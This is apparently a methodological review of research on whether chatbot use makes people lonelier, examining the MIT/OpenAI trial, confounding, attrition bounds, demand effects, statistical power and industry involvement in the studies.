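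Phang's team had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, so that they could measure how often people use it for emotional reasons without anyone reading the conversations. Five broad questions covered loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. Twenty narrower ones covered details such as whether the user was seeking comfort or the chatbot had called them "honey". They asked a narrow question only if the model had answered yes to a related broad one.

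This came to about 36 million answers. In their joint statement, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab describe an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". They probably mean these answers, since there were far fewer conversations.

Heavy users triggered all of these classifiers more often than a random sample of voice users did, and triggered some classifiers more than twice as often. But heavy users differed widely from one another. The researchers looked individually at about 6,000 heavy users who chatted mostly in English. For most classifiers, the majority of these people triggered them in very few conversations, often fewer than 1%. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

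A survey of 4,076 users, 1,743 of them heavy users, found only small differences between the heavy users and the random sample. In both groups, only a minority thought of ChatGPT as a friend or found it more comfortable than talking to people face to face. The survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many of the voice users it was meant to reach.

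The team also followed heavy users for up to three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, emotional conversations stayed as common or became rarer for most people, but became more common for a small group. Some of the declines may be an artifact, because people entered the group on an unusually busy day. For example, if someone talked to ChatGPT all weekend about a breakup and was asking it for recipes again by Wednesday, their emotional use would seem to be falling.

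None of this measures harm. Plenty of contented people might type "Thank you for being here", one of the phrases that the researchers gave the model as a sign of affectionate language. The study does show that any harm from emotional use would probably fall on a small share of users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a separate OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. That would be 600,000 of the 400 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in early 2025.

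### People choose voice, and they choose how long to chat

Before the main analysis, Phang's team ran the classifiers on 398,707 text and voice conversations. Most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. This difference alone does not show that speaking to a chatbot makes people emotional.

Among people who chose between voice and text themselves, voice users showed 3 to 10 times as much emotion as text users. That difference mostly disappeared in the trial, where the researchers assigned people to voice or text and found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotion. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

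The same could be true of time, most obviously if people who were already isolated chatted for longer. Participants in the trial with lower socialization scores at the start did use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Longer use was also associated with a larger fall in socialization over the month (−0.217).

However, the first correlation doesn't explain the second. People who started with low scores used the chatbot more and tended to improve a little, which should have made long use look slightly better. After adjusting for starting scores, the second correlation is almost unchanged, at about −0.22. If something other than the chatbot explains this link, it is probably something the first survey didn't measure, such as what happened to people during the month.

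### How a bad month can look like a harmful chatbot

Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on anyone. All the participants start out equally lonely, and most of them chat for 5 minutes a day and end the month as lonely as they began it. But a tenth of them lose a job or fall out with a friend during the month. This raises their loneliness by 0.5 points, and they chat for 15 minutes a day because they have more on their minds.

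| | Share of participants | Minutes a day | Change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 90% | 5 | 0 |
| Bad month | 10% | 15 | +0.5 |

A regression of loneliness on minutes draws a line through these two groups:

(0.5 − 0) ÷ (15 − 5) = 0.05 points per minute

The chatbot's true effect on loneliness is zero, but reading this estimate as causal would imply that half an hour of use a day raises loneliness by 1.5 points on a 1-to-4 scale.

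Adjusting for loneliness at the start makes no difference, because everyone started with the same score. A larger trial would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The chatbot could even be helping. If every minute of chatting reduced loneliness by 0.02 points, people having a bad month would still end up 0.3 points lonelier than the others, and the regression estimate would be 0.03 points of harm per minute.

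The example is exaggerated, but a mild version would produce the MIT result. The standard deviation of daily use in the example is 3 minutes. If a bad month raised loneliness by only 0.1 points, a person one standard deviation higher in use would be 0.03 points lonelier, the coefficient Fang's team reported in March. In a real trial, use also varies for reasons unrelated to people's troubles, so a bad month would have to raise loneliness by somewhat more than 0.1 points.

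### What assigning the minutes would show

Now suppose that the researchers toss a coin for each person and ask half of them to chat for 5 minutes a day and the other half for 15. About a tenth of each arm will have a bad month, so loneliness rises by an average of 0.05 points in both. The effect of a minute is then:

(average outcome in the 15-minute arm − average outcome in the 5-minute arm) ÷ (average minutes in the 15-minute arm − average minutes in the 5-minute arm)

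In the example this is 0 ÷ 10, or zero, which is correct. If each minute raised loneliness by 0.01 points, the arms would differ by 0.1 points, and the result would be 0.1 ÷ 10, or 0.01.

The calculation works even if people don't do quite what they were asked. If the first arm rises to 7 minutes and the second reaches only 12, the arms differ by 5 minutes and 0.05 points, which again gives 0.01 per minute.

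When a trial assigns people to different amounts of chatbot use, the estimated effect reflects only people whose use changed because of the assignment. It doesn't cover someone who chats for three hours a day whatever the researchers ask. Two arms also give only a straight line between use and harm. To find out whether harm starts above an hour a day, for example, researchers would need at least three arms, with one well above an hour.

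The assignment must also affect loneliness only by changing how long people chat. That is easy to arrange if everyone uses the same chatbot, but the MIT trial didn't meet this condition.

### Why the voice arms can't stand in for assigned minutes

The MIT trial randomly assigned how people chatted, not how long. People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.16 minutes a day and people with text for 4.35, so the assignment caused the difference of 1.81 minutes.

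Suppose people with the engaging voice had ended the month 0.06 points less lonely than people with text (an invented figure). The formula would give −0.06 ÷ 1.81, or about −0.033 points per extra minute of daily use. By that estimate, an extra half hour a day would reduce loneliness by about one point, or a third of the scale.

The voice could have affected loneliness in ways other than making people chat for longer, which the formula does not allow for. The researchers had instructed it to express feelings and reflect the user's emotions. If this cheered people up, the formula would attribute the improvement to the 1.81 minutes, and dividing by such a small number would make the effect of each minute look very large. The division also magnifies chance variation, so an uncertainty of 0.05 points either way in the difference between the arms would become about 0.8 points either way for half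 an hour of use.

Even the 1.81 minutes are doubtful, because Phang's team had no direct record of time spent typing and reading and estimated it from message times. They counted the gap between two messages if the second came within a minute, and 15 seconds otherwise. Two minutes spent composing a long question would therefore count as 15 seconds, and people are more likely to take that long in text than in speech. The team found that the same rule tended to underestimate voice time too, but it may undercount text by more. The undercount may partly explain why the text arms averaged less than the required five minutes.

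Comparing the engaging voice with the neutral one would avoid the mismatch between typing and speaking. But the two voices were designed to have different personalities, and daily use of them differed by only 0.6 minutes, so the magnification would be worse.

### The commentary in *Frontiers in Medicine*

In May 2025, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues criticized the March version of the MIT trial in *Frontiers in Medicine*. They pointed out that the trial had not assigned how long people chatted each day, and that people who were already lonely or distressed may well have chatted more. They thought this was a more likely explanation than harm from five minutes of chatting a day.

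Ophir and colleagues imagine a participant called Jonny, whose loneliness score falls from 32, the highest possible, to 22. He is still lonelier than most people at the end. If he also chatted a lot, they argue, the regression could link his heavy use to his high final score and miss his improvement. They recommend analyzing the change in each person's score instead.

The commentary is right about reverse causality, but Jonny is a bad example of it. The regression adjusts for starting loneliness, so it compares his final score of 22 with the score predicted for someone who started at 32. The commentary quotes a coefficient of 0.877 for starting loneliness. If an average person starts and ends the month at 17, Jonny's predicted score is 17 + 0.877 × 15, or about 30. He ends the month about 8 points less lonely than predicted, so his chatting would look helpful.

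Analyzing changes also has a drawback, because people with extreme scores on one survey tend to score closer to the average on the next, whatever happens in between. Phang and colleagues found signs of this in all four of the trial's outcomes. If the loneliest people chat the most, this drift alone would make heavy use look beneficial. Neither method corrects for the effects of a bad month. In the invented example, analyzing changes gives the same false 0.05 points per minute.

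The commentary's point about the low level of use is stronger, since five minutes a day with ChatGPT seems unlikely to make many people lonely. But such low use also means the trial can't show that heavy use is safe, as the commentary acknowledges.

The paper is less careful about good news. It says the main lesson should be that participants were less lonely on average at the end. But every participant used ChatGPT, so some or all of that fall could have happened without it. Phang's team says that if they ran the trial again, one thing they would add is a group without AI. Participants also socialized less on average by the end, which should count against ChatGPT if the fall in loneliness counts in its favor.

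Fang's team doesn't appear to have published a reply. They may have little to dispute, because they had already said in March that the link with daily use was not causal. The commentary's first recommendation is to vary usage time experimentally, which would settle the question better than reanalyzing the same data.

### Ranking the evidence on dose

The most useful way to rank these studies is by who decided how much people used AI. The table starts with the studies in which researchers decided.

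| How the amount of use was set | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned two lengths of abstinence | Zhao and colleagues | Slightly less loneliness after the longer break |
| Researchers assigned daily use or another condition | French trial by Fréget and colleagues | More loneliness with personal chats |
| Researchers assigned daily use or another condition | *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | No significant difference in loneliness between Replika and word games |
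| People chose, and researchers surveyed them again | Folk and Dunn | More isolation after more social use |
| People chose, within a trial | Fang and colleagues | Slightly worse outcomes with more minutes |
| People chose, and researchers compared groups | Phang and colleagues | More emotional conversations among heavy users |

The trial that varied a chatbot's warmth isn't in the table because it assigned participants to different levels of warmth, not different amounts of use.

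Studies in the top half of the table give some reason to think that using AI can make people slightly lonelier than using less of it or none. But each compares only two conditions, so they can't show whether a second hour of daily use does more harm than the first. In the studies that cover a range of use, people chose how much to use AI.

In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had used AI more beforehand did not benefit more from giving it up. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero (β = 0.002, p = 0.965). This is indirect evidence against the idea that more daily use does more harm, because heavier users should then have benefited more from stopping.

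That is fairly weak evidence against a steep dose-response relation. Judging by a similar test in the same trial, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, nearly as large as the average effect of the whole break, which was 0.10. Participants reported their own daily time, perhaps inaccurately. The trial also left out the lightest users and perhaps the very heaviest, so a real gradient could easily go unnoticed among those who remained.

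### Harm to a few people

An average effect near zero can hide a serious effect on a minority. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold chatbots, with a confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. If the warm chatbots had harmed one person in twenty by half a standard deviation and not affected anyone else, the average would have changed by only 0.025 standard deviations, well inside that interval. Slight gains among many people could also offset harm to a few.

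It doesn't follow that such harm exists, since almost any average is compatible with somebody being badly affected. To find out, researchers need to say in advance who they think is at risk and then test whether the chatbot affects those people differently. For heavy users, the regression would be:

loneliness at the end = α + β₁ × chat + β₂ × heavy + β₃ × (chat × heavy) + γ × loneliness at the start + error

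Here "chat" is 1 for people assigned to the chatbot, and "heavy" is 1 for people who were heavy users before the trial. The chatbot's effect is β₁ on everyone else and β₁ + β₃ on heavy users, so β₃ is the difference between the two effects. If β₁ were 0 and β₃ were 0.3 standard deviations, the average effect in a trial where one person in ten was a heavy user would be 0.03 standard deviations. Even the French trial was designed to detect only effects of 0.06 or larger.

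Researchers have to classify people by their use before assignment, preferably from account records. If they went by minutes of use during the trial, the assigned arm could affect who counted as a heavy user, and a bad month could put someone in that group. They also need to test β₃ itself. Finding a significant effect in heavy users and no significant effect in the rest isn't enough, because the two results could fall just either side of the significance threshold.

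Such tests need a lot of people. A two-arm trial needs about 350 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.3 between heavy users and everyone else, it would need about 3,900 if a tenth of the participants were heavy users. If the researchers made sure that half of them were, about 1,400 would do. (Adjusting for starting scores would lower all three numbers.)

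In the March analysis of the MIT trial, people who began with high emotional dependence or problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text, contrary to the usual fear about such users. This is close to a subgroup result, but the first scores were taken at the end of week one, and the result comes from the same set of analyses as the voice effects that the revised abstract no longer reports.

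When researchers can't tell beforehand who is at risk, they can count how many people in each arm got much worse. Suppose 5% of the control arm became lonelier by at least one standard deviation, compared with 8% of the chatbot arm. With 1,000 people in each arm, chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.007), even if average loneliness were the same in both arms. The count wouldn't show which people the chatbot harmed, because some of the 8% would have become much lonelier anyway.

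Neither test would detect very rare harm in an ordinary sample. If the people at risk were as uncommon as the 0.15% with signs of heightened attachment, a trial the size of the MIT one would include only one or two of them. Researchers would have to recruit them on purpose, but it would be hard to justify asking people who may already be too attached to a chatbot to use it more. They could instead recruit people who already chat for two hours a day and randomly limit half of them to thirty minutes. If the limited group ended up less lonely than the other half, that would be direct evidence that the extra time was harmful.

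## How drop-out, expectations and short duration limit the findings

A trial that limited heavy users to thirty minutes a day would probably lose some of them before the end, and the ones who missed their chatbot most might leave first. This loss of participants, called attrition, was modest in most of the trials, but most of the effects were small too. A small effect can come from who left, what participants thought the researchers wanted to hear, or when the trial stopped.

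### Who stayed to the end

| Study | People at the start | Finished | Whom the main analysis counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 | 981 (39%) | Finishers who also met rules about use and surveys |
| De Freitas and colleagues, seven-day trial | 826 | 676 (82%) | Only people who completed all seven days |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 155 (85%) | Only finishers |
| Kirk and colleagues, four-week trial | 2,028 | 89% | For ratings after each chat, everyone with at least one conversation |
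| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 500 (80%) | Everyone assigned, including people who broke the rules |
| Folk and Dunn (panel) | 2,149 | 979 (46%) answered all four surveys | People could miss a survey |
| Zhang and colleagues (panel) | 1,182 | 439 (37%) | Only people who answered both surveys |

The MIT Media Lab trial lost 61% of its participants in four weeks, which is unusual for such a short trial, though it isn't unusual for a panel to lose more than half its members over a year. In *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, Huang, Li and colleagues pooled 11 trials of chatbots for depression, whose final analyses covered 2,220 of 2,762 participants, or 80%. A demanding schedule can't fully explain the MIT trial's losses, because Kirk's participants also had to chat every weekday for four weeks and most of them finished.

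The MIT trial's strict exclusion rules probably explain some of the difference. Fang and colleagues excluded people who skipped the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages per session, hardly chatted before filling in the daily survey, or took more than 72 hours to return other surveys. They also excluded people who didn't stick to text or voice as assigned.

Two of these rules could have removed different kinds of people from the text and voice arms. The researchers note that people may put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time by voice, which makes it easier to reach ten messages by talking. The software blocked voice in the text arms but couldn't block typing in the voice arms, so mainly people in the voice arms could break the rule about modes, perhaps by typing when they wanted to discuss something private. If those people were lonelier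 than average, excluding them made voice look better than it was.

### What the finishers' average leaves out

Suppose that researchers give 100 people a chatbot. Eighty stay, and their loneliness improves by 0.2 points. The other 20 leave with no change. The average improvement among finishers is 0.2, but for the whole arm it is:

(80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0) ÷ 100 = 0.16

The gap would be larger if people dropped out because chatting made them feel worse. If the 20 people who dropped out had become 0.3 points lonelier, the average improvement would be only 0.10 points.

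In the seven-day trial, De Freitas and colleagues stopped inviting anyone who missed a day. The chatbot arm lost 23% of its participants and the control arm 14%, probably because the daily chat and its questions took about 20 minutes, while the control questionnaire took less than two. The researchers say this imbalance doesn't affect the drop in loneliness measured from before to after each chat, because that comparison involves only the chatbot arm. But people who didn't benefit from chatting had little reason to come back. If the 92 people who left would have felt no less lonely after chatting, the average drop for the whole arm would have been 4.6 points instead of 5.9.

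The team repeated its analysis with the drop-outs' completed days included, and again after matching people in the two arms on demographic characteristics. Both checks gave similar results, which makes a large error less likely. But they can't show how people would have answered after dropping out, and people with matching demographics may still feel very differently about talking to a chatbot.

### How far missing people could change a result

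Researchers can calculate the highest and lowest possible results, called bounds, without guessing what the missing people would have answered. In the simplest version, they assign the worst possible score to everyone missing from one arm and the best possible score to everyone missing from the other, then do the reverse.

Worst-case bounds, which assign missing participants the highest or lowest possible scores, would be useless for the MIT trial. Its loneliness scores run from 1 to 4, and 61% of participants are missing. If the losses were equal across the arms, the true difference between voice and text could lie anywhere from about −1.8 to +1.8 points.

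Even a small difference in loneliness between the people missing from each arm could matter. If those missing from the text arms were 0.13 points lonelier than those missing from the voice arms, this alone would create a difference of 0.08 points (0.61 × 0.13) among everyone who enrolled. The exclusion rules could have produced a gap that small.

A narrower method, called Lee bounds after the economist David Lee, works when one arm keeps more of its members than the other. In the seven-day trial, the control arm would have had 325 finishers if it had lost people at the chatbot arm's rate. It had 362, so 37 were surplus. Nobody knows which 37, so researchers would calculate the result once without the 37 loneliest people and once without the 37 least lonely. (The method assumes that being in the chatbot arm never made anyone more likely to stay.)

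Loneliness scores in that trial had a standard deviation of about 30 points, so removing the loneliest tenth of the control arm would lower its average by about 6 points. The chatbot arm was about 5 points less lonely than the control arm after chatting, so this would erase its advantage. Removing the least lonely tenth instead would roughly double the advantage.

Uneven drop-out also limits the follow-up in the deactivation trial. Two weeks after the break, 233 of 306 people in the two-week arm answered the survey (76%), compared with 209 of 319 in the one-day arm (66%). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, removing enough of the highest or lowest scorers from the two-week arm to equalize the response rates could move the result by about 0.26 standard deviations either way. Zhao and colleagues reported a difference of −0.16, so the bounds would run from about −0.42 to +0.10.

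These extremes are unlikely because nearly all the extra people would have to come from one end of the scale. But the calculation shows that a difference of ten percentage points in drop-out is enough to put effects of this size in doubt.

Chatbots don't consistently make people more or less likely to finish a trial. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in completion between the chatbot and control arms (odds ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 2.62). If 80% of a control arm finished, this interval would mean that between 70% and 91% of the chatbot arm did. They estimate that the odds ratio in a new trial could plausibly lie between 0.24 and 6.18, which would mean that between 49% and 96% of the chatbot arm finished, given the same control arm. Researchers therefore have to check whether completion differed between the arms in each trial.

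Researchers should probably check most carefully for differences in drop-out between arms when a trial varies a chatbot's warmth. In depression trials with more emotionally responsive chatbots, people were more likely to finish in the chatbot arm than in the control arm (odds ratio 3.03). With less responsive chatbots, there was no significant difference. These trials did not randomly assign people to more or less responsive chatbots, so other differences between the trials may explain the pattern, but a warm chatbot could plausibly keep people who would have quit with a cold one.

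### Participants know what they are doing

In a drug trial, a placebo keeps patients from knowing which arm they are in. That isn't possible when one arm chats with an AI and the other writes a diary. Participants can guess what each activity is supposed to do and may change their answers to match. Even small changes could matter, since half the people in an arm moving one answer by one step could produce an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

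In a single-session experiment, De Freitas and colleagues approximated a placebo by telling some participants that their chatbot was a human. After 15 minutes with a version of GPT-3, only 37% of them still believed this. The believers' loneliness fell by 9.9 points, compared with 6.8 for people who knew they were talking to an AI. But the believers started out lonelier, so they had more room to improve, and analyzing only them partly undoes the random assignment. More people might be deceived with a newer model, but few ethics committees would want researchers to maintain the deception for a month.

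Researchers can hide which version of a chatbot participants have more easily than they can hide whether participants have one at all. A participant in Kirk's trial could notice that her chatbot was friendly but had no other version to compare it with. Demand effects are therefore a smaller problem in trials that compare versions of a chatbot than in trials that compare a chatbot with something else.

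### Questions, payment and headlines

Many of the trials made their subject obvious. De Freitas's team reminded control participants that they would report their loneliness every day for a week. On the first day, the team also asked participants whether the questions were about loneliness, joint pain or nutritional advice, and excluded anyone who got this or a similar question wrong. This was a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it meant that everyone in the analysis knew what the researchers were studying.

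Participants could also roughly guess the result, since people who only imagined a week of chats predicted about three-quarters of the actual drop in loneliness. Much of the measured drop could therefore have come from participants reporting what they thought a chat should do instead of how they felt.

Two of the team's other findings make it less likely that this happened on a large scale. In a single-session experiment, people felt less lonely after chatting than they had predicted. If they had simply reported their expectations, the two ratings would have matched. In another experiment, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the chat, in case asking beforehand had drawn attention to it. People who had used the caring chatbot scored 11.3 points lower on loneliness than those who had used one limited to tasks such as grammar and arithmetic. The difference in final scores was 9.6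 points when the team had asked both before and after, so asking beforehand doesn't seem to create the effect.

In the Replika trial, Guingrich interviewed participants over Zoom on the first and last days, with questions that included what their close relationships were like and what would improve their social lives. These questions might prompt someone to call an old friend. Both arms had the interviews, so they wouldn't bias the comparison in an obvious direction, but they may have made the arms more alike.

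Researchers also paid participants. Fang's received $100 for completing the study, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* offered $110 plus up to $10 a week for doing the task daily. These payments help prevent drop-out, but they also lead people to chat because the daily task is due, while an ordinary user might open the app only when she feels lonely. That could make a chatbot look less useful than it is, or hide a habit of turning to it instead of a friend.

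Pay can also differ between arms. In the seven-day trial, someone who finished the chatbot arm earned $22 for about 2.3 hours. Someone in the control arm earned $17.10 for about ten minutes of questions, roughly eleven times as much per hour. The arms therefore differed in more than chatbot use, though it is hard to say what effect the pay difference had on people's answers.

News coverage may have influenced the later trials. The MIT results made headlines in March 2025, and by 2026 many participants had probably read that chatbots make people lonely. Random assignment spreads these readers evenly across the arms, but what they expect depends on their arm. People told to chat every day might look for signs of loneliness in themselves, and people told to give up AI might expect to feel better. These expectations would push the results of both the French trial and the deactivation trial in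 the direction the researchers found. None of the trials described here appears to have asked participants what they had read.

### Remedies for demand effects

| Remedy | Where researchers used it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Give the control arm a task | Replika trial, trial with Sam | People may expect more from a chatbot than from a crossword |
| Give the control arm a small dose | Deactivation trial | People may expect less from one day off than from fourteen |
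| Hide part of the aim | Replika trial | Questions about loneliness reveal much of it |
| Ask what people expect | De Freitas's experiments | Expectations may change during the trial |
| Record behavior | MIT, British and deactivation trials | Usage records don't show how people feel |
| Ask friends or relatives | Apparently nowhere | Friends may know which arm the person is in |

Guingrich and Graziano told participants as little as they could in advance. Participants answered the first survey before they knew about their daily task, and the researchers waited until the end to ask for permission to read the Replika conversations, so that people would chat more naturally. Both groups rated their activity as about equally helpful for their relationships, so the Replika users don't seem to have been much more inclined than the word-game players to credit their task with social benefits.

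The deactivation trial shows why it is useful to have records of behavior as well as self-reports. At the follow-up, people in the two-week arm reported spending much less time on AI than people in the one-day arm (β = −0.434, p < 0.001), but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference in minutes (β = −0.114, p = 0.80).

The usage records can't establish whether people exaggerated how far they had cut down, because the estimate from them is very imprecise. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.9 in either direction, so a drop as large as the one people reported is still consistent with the records. The records also cover only ChatGPT, and people who had broken their habit may have cut down on other assistants. Because the reported drop is unconfirmed, the same people's reports of seeing more friends should be treated with some caution.

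Reports from friends would help most with the outcomes that matter here. Researchers could ask each participant to name two people close to them, then ask those people how often they had met the participant and who had suggested meeting. The friends needn't know what the trial was about. This would cost more than another questionnaire and some participants would refuse, but a friend has less reason to give the answer the researchers seem to want.

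### One to six weeks

The loneliness trials lasted one to six weeks. Someone's mood can change during a single chat, but friendships usually weaken more slowly. A friend may hardly notice if a woman cancels one evening with him during a 28-day trial, but they may no longer be close if she cancels every other meeting for a year. Trials this short could miss such a change.

Relationships with chatbots also take time to form. Guingrich and Graziano cite research suggesting that it takes about a week of regular contact, which is about how long De Freitas's trial lasted. The two also describe a 12-week study of 28 fairly new Replika users, whose relationships with the chatbot developed gradually.

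Some effects were still growing when the trials stopped. In Kirk's trial, people who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than people who debated policy did, and the gap grew from 7.2 points out of 100 in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal information more than doubled, from 4.2 to 9.3 points. Because the trial ended then, it is unknown whether these gaps would have kept growing or leveled off.

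Effects can also fade. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations were 2.6 points more engaging than political ones in the first session, but had no significant advantage when averaged over the month. In an earlier three-week study that Guingrich and Graziano summarize, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku. They liked it less and told it less about themselves over time. Because some effects grow and others fade, a four-week result gives little basis for predicting effects over a year.

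Most people don't keep using a chatbot after a month of required use. Four weeks after the trial, only six of the 65 survey respondents from the Replika arm were still using it, while 26 of the 65 from the other arm were still playing word games. The people most likely to be harmed by years of using a companion chatbot may be those who would have continued.

### New users and old models

Requiring a minimum amount of use changes who uses a chatbot and how much. It keeps some people chatting who would otherwise have quit early, and it gives others a natural point to stop. In the MIT trial, 71.5% of participants had never tried a companion chatbot, and 69.6% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. The results therefore mostly describe people's first weeks with something unfamiliar, which may be more exciting or more awkward than using it a year later.

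The trials used models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, and companies have since released newer ones. Fang's team acknowledges that its findings are specific to ChatGPT and OpenAI's safeguards at the time, and that other companies may have designed their models for different kinds of conversation.

Commercial chatbots released from 2023 to 2025 became warmer by the equivalent of about 0.4 a year on the dose scale in Kirk's trial. If the trend continued, the typical model of 2026 would be at about 0.7, past the 0.5 at which attachment peaked. Companies may have stopped or reversed the trend, especially after complaints about flattery.

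The effect of one particular chatbot voice probably won't carry over to a newer one. If people become lonelier because they ask a chatbot instead of a relative, that effect should last longer, since a better chatbot would give them even less reason to ask the relative.

### What the MIT trial could detect

A result of no significant effect is informative only if the trial could have detected an effect worth knowing about. For two arms of equal size, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is about:

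2.8 × SD × √(1 − r²) × √(2 ÷ n)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores, r is the correlation between a person's first and last scores, and n is the number of people in each arm. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors a result needs to reach significance, and 0.84, the margin that gives an 80% chance of reaching it. A high r makes an effect easier to detect because researchers can predict most of a person's final loneliness from the first survey, which leaves less unexplained variation.

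The MIT trial had about 327 people for each version of the chatbot, and starting loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77. Assuming a correlation of 0.88:

2.8 × 0.77 × √(1 − 0.88²) × √(2 ÷ 327) ≈ 0.08

The trial could therefore detect a difference as small as about 0.08 points on the 1-to-4 scale, or a tenth of a standard deviation. This estimate treats 0.88 as the correlation between starting and final loneliness, but 0.88 is the regression coefficient for starting loneliness, which equals the correlation only if the final scores were as spread out as the first ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the smallest detectable difference would be 0.10 points.

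This casts more doubt on the voice effects in the March version. The neutral voice appeared to reduce loneliness by 0.04 points and the engaging voice by 0.03, both well below what the trial could reliably detect. By the calculation above, the standard error should be about 0.029, so an effect of 0.04 would have a p-value of about 0.16. Fang's team reported p = 0.005, which implies a standard error of about 0.014. Counting each person five times would reduce the standard error from 0.029 to 0.013, close to the implied 0.014.

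If the revised analysis is about as precise as this calculation, its margin of error is about 0.06 points either way. A non-significant estimate must then lie within 0.06 of zero, so the true difference between voice and text is unlikely to exceed about 0.11 points. That is slightly less than the difference if everyone in one arm changed one answer on the eight-question scale by one step. The null result therefore rules out moderate and large effects of voice on loneliness, at least among people who finished.

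It doesn't exclude an effect as small as the one in the deactivation trial, which was also about a tenth of a standard deviation, or larger effects in particular combinations. For example, with 109 people per arm, the threshold for comparing the engaging voice and text in personal conversations would be 0.14 points.

If all 2,539 people had stayed, the threshold for voice and text would have been about 0.05 points instead of 0.08. Not knowing how the missing people felt is a bigger problem than the lost precision, and power calculations don't account for it.

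### When the company helps with the study

Four of the March paper's 11 authors worked at OpenAI, whose product they were testing. OpenAI and MIT jointly obtained ethical approval for the trial. OpenAI's researchers removed personal details from the text and audio before passing them to the MIT team, so the MIT team depended on the company for its record of what people had said.

There is little sign that OpenAI's involvement made the results flattering. OpenAI published the paper even though it linked more ChatGPT use with more loneliness, and preregistration made it harder to drop an unwelcome outcome. A company's influence could be harder to notice in the choice of question, because every group in this trial used ChatGPT. A group without a chatbot could have shown that ChatGPT made people lonelier, which would have been much worse publicity for OpenAI. But cost or the researchers' own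 interest in design features may explain the omission just as well.

Other studies had looser ties to industry. An interview with Replika's chief executive and investors inspired De Freitas's research on whether companions reduce loneliness. But Harvard Business School provided some of the funding, and the team declared no conflicts of interest in that paper. The Flourish trial had closer ties, since two of its authors worked for the app's maker.

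The usual argument for working with companies is that only they hold the usage logs. This is a strong argument for studies of the heaviest users, because a university could recruit thousands of people and still find very few such users. It is weaker for ordinary trials, where researchers can get data in other ways. Guingrich and Graziano checked Replika use with screenshots and collected conversations from participants who agreed. De Freitas's team built its own chat app, Kirk's team ran a model that anyone can download, and Zhao's participants shared their own ChatGPT records.

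In a study of heavy users, a company could give up control without sharing the raw conversations. Outside researchers could choose the sample, write the questions and preregister the analysis, and the company could run that analysis on its own servers and publish the results, whatever they were.
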